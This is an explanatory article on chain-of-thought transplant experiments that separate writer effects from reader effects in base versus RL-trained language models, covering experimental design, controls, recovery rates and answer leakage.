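# Transplanting chain-of-thought traces between base and reasoning-trained language models

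## What it means for a reasoning gain to lie in the text or in the weights

Transplanting chain-of-thought traces is an experimental method for finding out why reinforcement learning makes language models better at problems they reason through in writing. A trace, or chain of thought, is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Researchers give one model's trace to another model and compare the final answers. The two models are normally the same network before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The earlier version, called the base model, has learned to predict the next word of a very large body of text, which can already include worked-out reasoning. The later version is called the RL-trained model.

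In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 10.00% to 19.32% on 120 problems from AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers. The average length of its traces also roughly doubled, from 3,248 tokens to 6,504. The word "Wait" went from about 0.3 appearances per response to 5.7, and most responses now opened in nearly the same way. These changes alone don't establish whether the longer, more self-interrupting text produces the better answers, or whether the network got better at mathematics in some way that the text does not show.

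### Tokens, traces and rewards

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network takes in the problem and everything written so far, and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software picks one of them, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response is the product of the steps:

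p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the problem and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the successive tokens. Each token becomes an input to every later step, so one early word can change thousands of later ones. In a standard model, the text is the only thing that carries over from one step to the next. The software stores intermediate results to save time, but the same weights would compute them again from the same text. A pasted trace therefore puts the network in the same state as an identical trace it wrote itself, which makes transplants possible.

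Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) got its name from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training models after pretraining. Earlier practice scored responses with a second, learned model. RLVR puts a checking function in its place: a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct, zero otherwise. *ReSyn* (2026) gives a plain account of one round. The model samples several candidate solutions to a question, the checker marks each one 1 or 0, and an update to the weights makes the rewarded solutions likelier and the failed ones less likely. Over many rounds this pushes up the average reward,

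J(θ) = E[ r(o, a) ],

where o is an output sampled from the model with weights θ, a is the reference answer, and r is the checker's verdict. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), which states the objective in this form, adds that large-scale RLVR encourages longer chains of thought before the answer.

The checker grades only the final answer, not the steps before it, though some set-ups add a small reward for format. A weight change can raise the reward by improving the trace, or by making the model more likely to answer correctly from the same trace. No term in the objective separates these two effects, so the objective alone cannot show which of them training produced.

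### Weights write the text

Whether a reasoning gain lies in the text or in the weights is a poorly posed question, because RLVR changes only the weights, and the weights produce the text. In a trivial sense, the whole gain lies in the weights. The open question is how the changed weights help. They might help only through the tokens they generate, in which case the base model would do just as well if given the same trace. Or they might also let the trained model outperform the base model when both are given the same trace.

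Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, write this down for the opening words of a response. Call the opening c and everything after it y. Then

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c).

Training can change how likely the model is to begin in a certain way, p(c | x), how it continues after a given beginning, p(y | x, c), or both. When the opening is supplied from outside, only p(y | x, c) is compared. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the response into larger pieces, a reasoning strategy and then an answer given that strategy. In one example, a coding question asks for the smallest difference between array elements that lie at least a certain distance apart. Sixteen responses from Qwen3-14B-Base used three different strategies. After reinforcement learning, all sixteen used one of those three,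 a comparison of neighbouring values found by binary search. Training clearly changed which strategy the model writes down, but counting strategies cannot determine whether the trained model also carries out a binary search more reliably once it has started one.

Whether a reasoning gain lies in the text or in the model's handling of it depends on where the experimenter makes the cut between the two. Whatever comes before the cut counts as text, and whatever the model does after it, including further writing, counts as handling. In a transplant, the cut falls where one model stops and the other takes over. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) feeds both models identical text and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. At this scale, every effect of training is a difference in handling, because a single step of the network only processes fixed text. Over thousands of steps, these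 differences add up to a different trace, which counts as text if the cut comes after it.

### Four cells

The writer is the model that produces the trace, and the reader is the model that receives the trace and then gives an answer. The base model and the reasoning-trained model (RL) can each take either role, which gives four pairings. A(w,r) is the accuracy when w writes the trace and r reads it. A(base,base) and A(RL,RL) are the two models' ordinary scores, provided the reader finishes in its usual way. Measuring A(RL,base) and A(base,RL) requires a transplant.

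The quantity to explain is the total gain, A(RL,RL) − A(base,base). The writer effect is the change in accuracy from changing who wrote the text while the reader stays the same. The reader effect is the change from changing who receives the same text. The following percentages are invented, purely to show the arithmetic:

| Invented example | Base model reads | RL-trained model reads |
|---|---|---|
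| Base model writes | 10 | 11 |
| RL-trained model writes | 18 | 20 |

The total gain is 10 points. The writer effect is 18 − 10 = 8 with the base model as reader and 20 − 11 = 9 with the RL-trained model as reader. The reader effect is 11 − 10 = 1 on base text and 20 − 18 = 2 on RL text.

Swap the writer and then the reader, and the gain splits into 8 + 2. Swap the reader and then the writer, and it splits into 1 + 9. Both add up to 10, and nothing in the data favours one order over the other. But 8 + 1, each effect measured against the untrained pair, comes to only 9. The missing point is the interaction:

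A(RL,RL) − A(RL,base) − A(base,RL) + A(base,base) = 20 − 18 − 11 + 10 = 1.

The RL-trained reader gains one point more than the base reader from the switch to RL text. The share of the gain that is in the text is therefore 80% or 90%, depending on whether the text or the weights are swapped first. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only one would not learn that the other existed. Any such percentage only summarizes the four cells, which are the actual result.

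Statisticians have long studied this problem as mediation analysis. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) uses the example of a job-search workshop that improves unemployed people's mental health, partly by getting them back into work. The improvement that comes through re-employment is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. In a transplant, the training corresponds to the workshop and the trace to the new job, so the writer effect is indirect and the reader effect is direct. *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) showed that the interaction can be counted separately. The gain in the invented example would then split into 8 points from the writer, 1 from the reader and 1 that needs both.

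The crossed cells cannot be observed in people. No one can attend the workshop and also have the employment status that they would have had without it, and Steen and Vansteelandt stress that estimates of these effects rest on assumptions that no study design can verify. With language models, the experimenter has both sets of weights and the trace is text, so they can run the crossed combinations directly. A pasted trace may still be unlike what the receiving model would usually write, and a poor score may then reflect that unfamiliarity as much as the trace's content.

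Many designs still leave a cell empty. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) passes traces from "provider" models to "receiver" models, and in its main experiments the provider is the stronger of the two. Together with the models' ordinary scores, this fills three of the four cells and leaves out the stronger model using the weaker model's trace. In the invented example, an experimenter with only those three scores would find the 8 + 2 split but could not discover the 1 + 9 split or the interaction.

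The interaction is also the hardest of these numbers to estimate precisely. It combines four measurements, so if each has an independent error of equal size, its standard error is twice that of a single cell. Zhang and colleagues report that the base model's accuracy on their 120 problems ranged from about 8.2% to 10.26% across repeated runs, and noise of that size would hide a one-point interaction. The size of the interaction also depends on whether it is measured in differences or ratios. In ratios, the RL-trained writer multiplies the base reader's accuracy by 1.8, and the RL-trained reader multiplies accuracy on base text by 1.1. Together they predict 10 × 1.8 × 1.1 = 19.8 for the RL-trained reader on RL-trained text. The invented value is 20, so the one-point interaction in differences almost disappears in ratios.

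### What each simple answer predicts

Suppose again that the base model scores 10 on its own and the RL-trained model 20. The simple accounts of the gain then differ only in the crossed cells (these numbers are invented as well):

| Account of the gain | RL writes, base reads | Base writes, RL reads | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text matters | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Only the handling of text matters | 10 | 20 | 0 |
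| Neither helps without the other | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Either is enough alone | 20 | 20 | −10 |

If only the text of a trace matters, accuracy depends on which model wrote it and not on which model reads it. If the gain comes only from how a model uses the trace, then accuracy depends on the model reading it, and the reasoning-trained model does as well from a base model's trace as from its own. People who argue over whether a gain lies in the text or in the weights usually have one of these two cases in mind.

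The other rows are less tidy but quite possible. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero while the total effect is not. Traces could work the same way if training taught a model to write notes that only the trained model can use. A researcher who ran only the transplant from the RL-trained writer to the base reader would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that the text contributed nothing to the gain.

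When the reader may continue reasoning before it answers, it becomes likely that either a trained model's trace or trained weights will be enough alone. A trained reader given a poor base trace can abandon it, start over, and score 20 without using the text. It can't do this if it must answer immediately. The four scores in the table therefore hold only for the rule under which they were measured, and an experimenter who changes the rule has to measure all four again.

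The interaction can average zero over a whole benchmark even if it is large and positive on some problems and equally large and negative on others.

### Why the difference matters

The four cells help show what reinforcement learning teaches. If accuracy depends on which model wrote the trace, training has mostly taught the network which text to produce, and the base model could already make use of such text. Methods that use less compute to elicit that text might then recover much of the gain. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) describes roughly this kind of training, which keeps the usual right-or-wrong reward but freezes the model's weights and changes only a short learned prefix. If accuracy depends on which model reads the trace, giving the base model a reasoning-trained model's trace will not reproduce the gain, because training has improved what the network computes from the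 same text. Neither outcome settles whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or brings out existing ones, since a model may be able to use a trace that it would never have written.

Whether the gain lies in the text or in the weights also affects what people can learn from reading traces. If it is purely a writer effect, its cause is somewhere in the text, so someone comparing traces from before and after training has the relevant evidence. The cause may still be hard to find if it is spread over small wording choices that readers overlook. If there is a large reader effect, the trained model would answer correctly more often than the base model even when both received exactly the same trace, and inspecting that trace would not reveal why.

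A transplant does not test whether a trace accurately describes how its writer reached the answer. In a provider–receiver study, Cheng and colleagues treat traces as texts that can be useful to another model even where they do not faithfully reflect the computation of the model that wrote them. Research on that kind of faithfulness uses the same split into direct and indirect effects, but it keeps one model and varies the problem. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) measures the direct effect by changing the question while keeping the reasoning chain fixed, and the indirect effect by swapping the chain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) does something similar with hints that point to a particular answer, and found that the balance between the two effects varied with the kind of hint. The hint it labels "Metadata" acted mostly directly, while "Black Squares" generally had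 a larger effect through the text. If the split varies that much with the hint, a writer effect measured for one training run on one benchmark is weak evidence about the effect for another run or benchmark.

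## Choosing the model pair, the controls and the measure

The cleanest pair is a base model and the same model after RLVR, with no other training in between, so that differences between the two can be attributed to reinforcement learning.

Many published reasoning models don't fit this description. Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the tokens of solutions from another source. If a stronger model wrote those solutions, the result is a distilled model. Comparing a base model with a distilled one measures the effect of imitation, or the combined effect of imitation and reinforcement learning if the second followed the first. The two kinds of training also change a model differently. On Qwen2.5-32B, *Sparse but Critical* found that supervised fine-tuning shifted next-token probabilities at far more positions than reinforcement learning did.

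An experimenter could instead compare a distilled model with the same model after reinforcement learning. That isolates the last stage of training, but the distilled model already writes long, self-checking traces, so the comparison misses whatever it learned by imitation. The gain may also be too small to break into parts. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested published models under uniform conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, and one of its RL-trained descendants, Open-RS1, scored 28.9%, with standard deviations of about five points. Of the descendants they tested at that size, only DeepScaleR, at 37.0%, improved robustly across benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on base models gave clearer gains. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500,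 a set of 500 competition problems.

The provider–receiver study by Cheng and colleagues uses seven models from several families, all already trained to reason. Its readers differ in size, pretraining data and training method, and any of these could produce a reader effect. The study is useful for its procedures, but it can't show what reinforcement learning added.

"Base model" is a loose term. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 base models questions with no instructions, and the models answered every one instead of continuing the text in some other way. The researchers suspect that the developers included question-and-answer text in pretraining. An experimenter cannot undo such pretraining, and a gain measured on one of these models may not carry over to a base model pretrained on different data.

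These experiments require the weights of both models, so the evidence is limited to open models, mostly of modest size. Zhang and colleagues use models with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest pair in *Sparse but Critical* has 32 billion. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts hints into the reasoning of much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, but compares each model only with itself. It is still unknown whether the results hold for the largest commercial models.

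### The Qwen3-4B pair

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first. They removed training problems that duplicated AIME 2022 or 2023 and chose the final version of the model using its accuracy on held-out training problems rather than its AIME scores.

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to each problem and scores each response by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely.

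In this run each group had eight responses, with a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. The model learned nothing from a problem it got right all eight times or wrong all eight times, because every response's reward then equalled the group mean.

For the main evaluation, each model generated 16 responses to each of the 120 problems from AIME 2022 to 2025, with at most 8,192 tokens per response. The accuracies given earlier, 10.00% and 19.32%, are averages over these responses (pass@1). The same training raised accuracy on the easier MATH-500 from 71.1% to 84.4%.

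### Settings that can change the result

The two models should share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. An experimenter can still paste a whole trace into a model with a different tokenizer, which will split the text differently. But comparing or exchanging single tokens is much harder unless both models number their tokens in the same way, as a base model and its RL-trained descendant normally do.

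A prompt template is the fixed wording and markup placed around a question, and it can affect a model's score more than training does. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 38.2% with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own mathematics template and 0.0% with DeepSeek's R1 template. The 1.5-billion-parameter version averaged 33.1%, 24.2% and 7.9% under the same conditions. After reinforcement learning on a suitable set of questions, the smaller model reached about 40% in all three conditions. Training appears to have added about 32 points with the worst template but only about 7 with no template. Liu and colleagues conclude that a mismatched template destroys an ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds.

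Transplants have the same problem. If the template confuses the base model, a pasted trace may help by getting it past the confusing part. Zhang and colleagues give both models the same prompt, which is fair in one sense but doesn't remove this risk. In 42.8% of the responses they examined, the base model's most probable first word was "Assistant", a label that belongs to the template. Some of the 9.32-point gain may therefore come from the trained model coping better with the prompt. Scoring the base model under several templates and using the best result as the baseline would help check this.

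Reasoning models also use markers, often called think tags, to separate the trace from the final answer. The experimenter adds the end marker to force an answer, or omits it to let the reader continue the trace. Cheng and colleagues copy only the text between the writer's markers and put it into the reader's format. Otherwise, a reader might do badly because it wasn't trained on the writer's markers.

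Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable one. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied it between 0 and 1 and found that accuracy changed by up to 15 points. They recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model. The drawback for a transplant is that the two models can then differ in temperature as well as weights. Zhang and colleagues used 0.6 for both models.

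The token limit affects the two models unequally. In the Qwen3-4B pair, the RL-trained model's average response fills about 79% of the limit, compared with about 40% for the base model's. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that low limits reduce accuracy and that responses close to the limit are almost always wrong. A higher limit might therefore have widened the gap between the two models. With free continuation, the experimenter must decide whether the pasted text counts towards the limit. If it does, a reader given 6,000 tokens has only 2,192 left to finish. If it doesn't, the finished response can be longer than either model could have written alone.

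Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the same model's score on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, so all four cells should be run on the same machines with the same software.

A single AIME year has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated evaluations with 20 different random seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. They advise at least ten runs on benchmarks of this size. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), which uses 50 runs, warns that even two sets of five runs can differ. Extra runs reduce the error from random sampling but not the error from the choice of problems, which is a good reason to pool four years of AIME.

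### The recovery rate

The recovery rate expresses the result of an intervention on the base model as a share of the gain from training:

R = [pass@1(intervention) − pass@1(base)] / [pass@1(RL) − pass@1(base)].

A recovery rate of 0% means that the intervention did not change the base model's accuracy, and 100% means that it raised that accuracy to the RL-trained model's level. If the intervention gives the base model a complete trace from the RL-trained model, the numerator is the writer effect with the base model as reader. The recovery rate is then the share of the gain that comes from swapping the text before the weights. It does not measure the effect of swapping the weights first.

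Zhang and colleagues report an intervention, a decoder that borrows occasional tokens from the RL-trained model, that scored 18.44%. With 1,920 responses per condition, the three percentages correspond to 192 correct responses for the base model, 354 for the intervention and 371 for the RL-trained model. The recovery rate is

R = (354 − 192) / (371 − 192) = 162 / 179 = 90.5%.

The 95% interval for the recovery rate runs from 77.0% to 108.6%. Zhang and colleagues calculated it with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular problems in the test. They drew 120 problems from the original 120 with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all, and recalculated all three accuracies and the recovery rate. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the recovery rates as the interval.

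The upper end of the interval can validly exceed 100% because the recovery rate is a ratio of two differences and has no cap at 100%. The intervention did worse than the RL-trained model overall, but it did better on 18 individual problems and worse on 22. When a resampled set contains enough of the 18, the intervention comes out ahead and the ratio exceeds 100%. The gain in the denominator also varies between resamples, and a small denominator exaggerates any difference. On MATH-500, the recovery rate itself was 106.6%.

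The interval applies only to this RL-trained model, and a second training run might have produced a different one. It also doesn't account for changes that affect a whole evaluation run at once. The base model's results ranged from 8.2% to 10.26% between runs, so a rerun at the low end with no intervention would have a "recovery rate" of −19% against the 10.00% baseline.

This variation matters more when the intervention's effect is small, because an error of one point in the base score changes the recovery rate R by roughly (1 − R)/9.32. The intervention that scored 18.44% would have a recovery rate of 92.1% with a base score of 8.2% and 90.3% with a base score of 10.26%. A hypothetical intervention that scored 12% would recover 34% of the gain with a base score of 8.2% but only 21% with a base score of 10.00%. An error in the intervention's own score matters more, changing R by almost 11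 percentage points for each point of error. Small recovery rates from a single run are therefore unreliable, and a new intervention needs a base run made under the same conditions.

Recovery rates for different interventions also shouldn't be added, because two interventions may fix the same responses and the sum would count those responses twice.

### How formatting can pass for reasoning

The checker scores a response by its final answer, which must be in a specified form. A model that solves the problem but never states its answer in that form gets no credit, so learning to do so raises accuracy even if the model gets no better at mathematics.

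During the Qwen3-4B training run, the share of responses with no valid final answer fell from 40.8% to 2.7%. The median response length rose from 521 tokens to 3,917, and accuracy on the training problems rose from 7.1% to 50.3%. By a rough calculation, the change in format could explain 4.6 of the 43.2 points gained in accuracy. At the start, 59.2% of responses had a valid answer, and about 12% of those were correct. If training had changed only the share with a valid answer, accuracy would have reached about 11.7%.

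These figures come from training, where the prompt asked for the answer on a last line beginning "Answer:". The AIME evaluation asked for it in a box, and about 12.2% of the base model's responses there had no final answer. By the same reasoning, giving all of them an answer would raise the base score from 10.00% to about 11.4%, an increase equal to about 15% of the gain. This assumes that they would have been right as often as the other responses. That probably overestimates their accuracy, since about 6.7% of the base model's responses ended in repetition. Formatting seems to explain only a small part of the gain, but that part is large enough to be mistaken for a modest transplant effect.

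A transplant can carry over the answer format as well as the reasoning. A base reader that often forgets to box its answer may do so reliably after reading a trace that ends with a box. One remedy is to end every trace, including the base model's own, with the same cue. For AIME, Cheng and colleagues use "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is:" and expect a boxed integer after it. If the base model's score rises when the cue follows its own traces, part of the original gap came from failing to give a final answer in the required format. Reporting the share of invalid answers in each of the four cells would help show this.

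Length is a less obvious confound. The standard form of GRPO divides the update from each response by the number of tokens in it. Liu and colleagues showed that a long wrong answer then receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which pushes the model towards long wrong answers. When they removed both this division and the one by the group's standard deviation, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not drop. Growth in length during training is therefore poor evidence of better reasoning, and the extra tokens in a pasted trace need a separate control.

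### Control arms

If the base model does better after reading the RL-trained model's trace, the experimenter has to rule out simpler explanations before crediting the reasoning in the trace. Each control gives the base model different text and keeps everything else the same. If the real trace clearly beats a control, the explanation paired with that control is not enough to account for the improvement.

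| Text given to the reader | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| No text | The reader could answer without help |
| The reader's own trace | Cutting and pasting changes the score |
| Other text of the same length | Any extra tokens would help |
| A base-model trace written at lower temperature | Less random writing is enough |
| The RL-trained model's trace without its answer | The reader copies the answer |
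| The RL-trained model's trace for another problem | The style helps whatever the content |

In the no-text arm, a reader that can continue freely gets its ordinary score, while a reader forced to answer immediately must do so without any reasoning. Cheng and colleagues found that readers already differed in this arm on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this control, those differences would look like differences in how well the readers use a trace.

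The reader model's own trace should go through the same steps as the foreign trace, including any truncation and any answer cue. The procedure itself may raise or lower the model's score, so its ordinary score is not an adequate baseline.

Control text of the same length is hard to find. The longest traces from the base model would be a poor choice, because Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a model's longer responses are more often wrong, so transplanted traces would beat them too easily. Wang and colleagues give a better example, although they supply only the opening and let the model write the rest. With no opening supplied, 41.5% of responses were correct. After one pair of random tokens, responses averaged 6,901 tokens and 42.3% were correct. After their chosen opening, a paragraph break and "Okay", responses averaged 6,700 tokens and 76.9% were correct, so a longer response was not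 sufficient for high accuracy.

The lower-temperature arm is needed because reinforcement learning makes a model's output less varied. If training only made the model stick to its most probable words, the base model could do the same at a lower temperature, without training. In a single run at temperature zero, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 14 of the 120 AIME problems, or 11.7%, compared with 10.00% under ordinary sampling. Both scores are well below the RL-trained model's 19.32%, but one run is weak evidence for the difference of under two points between them.

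Removing the answer from the trace matters most when the reader must answer at once. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a trace containing only "the answer is 5" has hardly any reasoning, yet a weaker model could use it to score perfectly. Cheng and colleagues searched each AIME trace for the correct answer as a separate number. Among cases where the writer was right and a reader forced to answer at once also became right, the reader's first correct answer came at or after the point where that number appeared 94.5% of the time.

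Searching for the number is a crude test because an answer such as 12 may appear early as an unrelated intermediate value. Deleting the number may also leave too much behind. One response printed by Zhang and colleagues ends with "51+67-1=117", and without the 117 a reader only has to do a simple sum. A stricter control also removes the last calculation. It should treat wrong answers the same way, because a reader that can copy the wrong answers but not the right ones will score too low.

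A trace from another problem keeps the trained model's tone, layout and habit of checking but removes the relevant content. A training experiment in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) suggests that such a trace may still help. A model trained on mismatched traces answered 82% of familiar kinds of grade-school problems correctly, even though every trace it wrote belonged to a different problem. Another model, trained on traces with 30% of their sentences shuffled, scored 75% on problems at a set level of difficulty, against 25% for a model trained with no trace. These models had learned to work with defective traces. A model given a transplanted trace has had no such training, so a defective one may simply confuse it. The model can therefore score lower with a mismatched trace than with no trace, and in that case comparing the real trace only with the mismatched one would overstate how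 much the real trace helps.

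## Giving the reader a complete trace and forcing an answer

In the simplest transplant, the reader receives the writer's whole trace and must answer immediately. It has no room to correct a mistake or start again, so its answer depends on what it can extract from the trace within the few tokens of the answer.

### The procedure

The writer solves each problem once, in its usual way, and every reader gets the same saved trace. Most reasoning models follow the trace with a short final response that gives the answer, and the experimenter removes this response. A model trained directly from a base model may instead end its reasoning with a boxed answer and write no separate response. The experimenter then has to choose where the reasoning stops, using a rule that treats both writers alike.

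The experimenter puts the trace after the problem in the reader's prompt, where the reader's own reasoning would normally go, then adds an end marker to close the reasoning section and a cue for the answer. For MMLU-Pro, Cheng and colleagues end the cue with an open bracket, so that the natural next token is an option letter. They sample five answers from the reader for each trace and use the most common one, which is not quite the same measure as pass@1. An end marker may have no effect on a base model, so the cue has to stop the reasoning by itself. The experimenter should check that the reader answers instead of continuing the solution.

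The reader's accuracy is how often its answer is correct, and its agreement with the writer is how often their answers match. Agreement shows whether the reader adopted the trace's conclusion, right or wrong. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) point out in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* that agreement is most informative when the writer is wrong. Two models may both be right because each knows the answer, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

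### Weak readers reach the writer's level

Cheng and colleagues paired three writers (Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B) with four weaker readers (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-0.6B, SmolLM3-3B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1), making twelve pairs on each benchmark. They tested these on AIME 2024 to 2026, MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and what each person owns. A ZebraLogic answer counts as correct only if every entry in the solution is right.

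When given complete traces, the readers scored almost as high as the writers. The first two columns below show averages of the models' own scores, in percent, and the last shows the remaining gap in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Writers on their own | Readers on their own | Gap with a complete trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 77.0 | 34.4 | 0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.0 | 57.3 | 0.46 |
| ZebraLogic | 88.6 | 26.2 | 3.63 |

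The gaps in the last column average over forced answers and answers given after free continuation, so the gaps for forced answers alone may differ somewhat. The researchers' rough check suggests that part of the ZebraLogic gap comes from answers in the wrong format. On AIME, one problem is worth 1.1 points, so the average pair differed by much less than one problem.

The AIME readers started 42.6 points behind the writers and made up more than 99% of the difference. If the writer had been an RL-trained model and the reader its own base model, this recovery rate would have looked like decisive evidence that the gain from RL lies in the text.

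### Why copying hides the reader effect

A correct answer would be weak evidence that the reader understood the trace, because a trace usually states the answer somewhere, and the reader can copy it without understanding the reasoning around it.

Suppose that every trace states the writer's answer. The reader copies it with probability k and otherwise works out an answer from the rest of the text, which is correct with probability g. If the writer's accuracy is a, then

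A(w, r) = k × a + (1 − k) × g.

Skill in using the reasoning enters only through g. If the base reader and the RL-trained reader copy equally often, the reader effect is

(1 − k) × [g(RL) − g(base)].

Suppose training improves g by 20 points and both readers copy 98% of the time. The measured reader effect is then 0.4 points, too small for a benchmark of this size to detect. The four cells would show almost only a writer effect, even though training had greatly improved the model's handling of text.

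If the base model matches the RL-trained model's score when given its complete trace, then getting from finished reasoning to a stated answer did not require the training. The gain must have arisen earlier, while the RL-trained model was writing the trace. Part of the gain may come from that model making better use of its own partial work, which counts as a writer effect here because the results are already in the text.

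A failure can be more informative than a success. If a base reader scores well below the writer even though the trace contains the answer, it probably has trouble with the prompt format or with the trace's length or wording, and the experimenter should fix that problem before running subtler tests.

### When the answer first appears

To see what the readers were using, Cheng and colleagues split each trace at sentence boundaries into ten segments of similar length. They forced an answer after the first segment, after the first two, and so on up to the complete trace. For each run, they recorded where the reader first answered correctly and where the trace first stated the correct answer (the point of answer leakage).

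On AIME, the researchers found leakage by searching for the numerical answer. On MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic, where an answer can take several forms, they used another language model to look for the first complete statement of it. They checked 50 of the model's judgements on each benchmark and agreed with all of them.

On AIME, 94.5% of first correct answers came at or after leakage, but this pattern reverses when readers may continue reasoning. When readers had to answer immediately, their own math ability made little difference. With Qwen3-4B as the writer, the four readers' accuracy curves almost overlapped, although their own AIME scores ranged from 15.6% to 45.6%.

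This is consistent with copying but doesn't prove it. The correct number usually appears just as the reasoning behind it is completed, and one segment, a tenth of the trace, can easily contain both. A reader that followed the last few steps and did the final calculation itself would first answer correctly in the same segment as a reader that copied. Chance appearances of the number also inflate the 94.5% figure.

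On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the answer appeared in the trace. Cheng and colleagues attribute this largely to the readers' prior knowledge, but luck probably contributed too. Each question has ten options, so a blind guess is right one time in ten, and a reader whose guess changes from prefix to prefix has several chances to guess correctly. Lucky guesses are rare on AIME, where answers range from 0 to 999. Counting only answers that stay correct for the rest of the trace would reduce the effect of luck.

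ZebraLogic falls in between, with 40.1% of first correct answers coming before the complete solution. But by the time a reader was first correct, the trace had already stated 82.8% of the solution's entries on average. The judging model also counted a solution as leaked only if the trace gave all of it in one continuous statement. A trace that scattered all the entries over several paragraphs would not count, although a reader could collect them. Some of the 40.1% may therefore be copying too.

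Results differ across the three benchmarks because the forced-answer test measures different things on each. On AIME it mostly measures whether the trace contains the answer, while on MMLU-Pro it also measures the reader's own knowledge.

### Removing stated answers

A trace can still leak the answer after the experimenter discards the writer's final response. In one AIME trace printed by Cheng and colleagues, the correct answer first appears 70% of the way through, and the remaining 30% can repeat it. To prevent this leakage, the experimenter has to edit the trace or cut it short.

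Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, use another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to edit the traces. They prompt it to delete every sentence that states the final answer, result or conclusion and to leave all other sentences unchanged. The prompt does not include the correct answer, so the instruction applies equally to right and wrong conclusions.

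They measured the effect on MedCalc-Bench, where a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical value. The weakest of their five readers, a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model, scored 10% with an empty trace. Its accuracy with various traces, on 100 problems, was as follows:

| Writer of the trace | Full trace | Stated answers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B itself | 13% | 14% |
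| GPT-OSS-20B | 39% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 41% | 34% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | 31% |

The GPT-OSS trace raised the small reader's accuracy by 29 points over the empty trace, and removing the stated answers reduced that gain by 13 points. Averaged over all five readers, removing the answers from the three stronger writers' traces lowered accuracy by only two to four points. The larger readers could presumably finish the calculation or do it without help. A base model is probably closer to the small reader in this respect, so leakage would affect its accuracy more than the averages suggest. But with 100 problems, each score has a standard error of up to five points, so the 7-point drops could be noise.

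The 16 points that remained after removal may not be due to better reasoning. An edited trace can still contain an unfinished last calculation, the answer in another form, such as a fraction or a value in different units, or a check that substitutes the answer into the original equation. It may also include reasons to rule out every multiple-choice option but one, or most of the completed grid for a logic puzzle. It is hard to separate a leaked answer from a nearly finished derivation, and deleting more of the trace also removes more of the real reasoning. The resulting gaps may confuse a reader that could have followed the original.

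Cutting the trace before the correct answer first appears avoids the gaps but loses everything afterwards, including useful checks. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* used this method to see whether leakage had distorted its ranking of twelve writers by how much their unfinished traces helped weaker models. The new ranking was similar to the original, with an average correlation of 0.84. This suggests that leakage did not greatly distort the order of the writers, but all their scores could have fallen without changing it. The weaker models could also write up to 1,024 tokens before answering, so the result does not carry over directly to forced answers.

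Aggarwal and colleagues' results may show how much depends on removing the stated answer from the trace. Their seven readers, general-purpose models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, agreed with the writers on 96.6% of questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They had instructed the writers to end with "The final answer is" and a value, which a reader could copy if the line stayed in.

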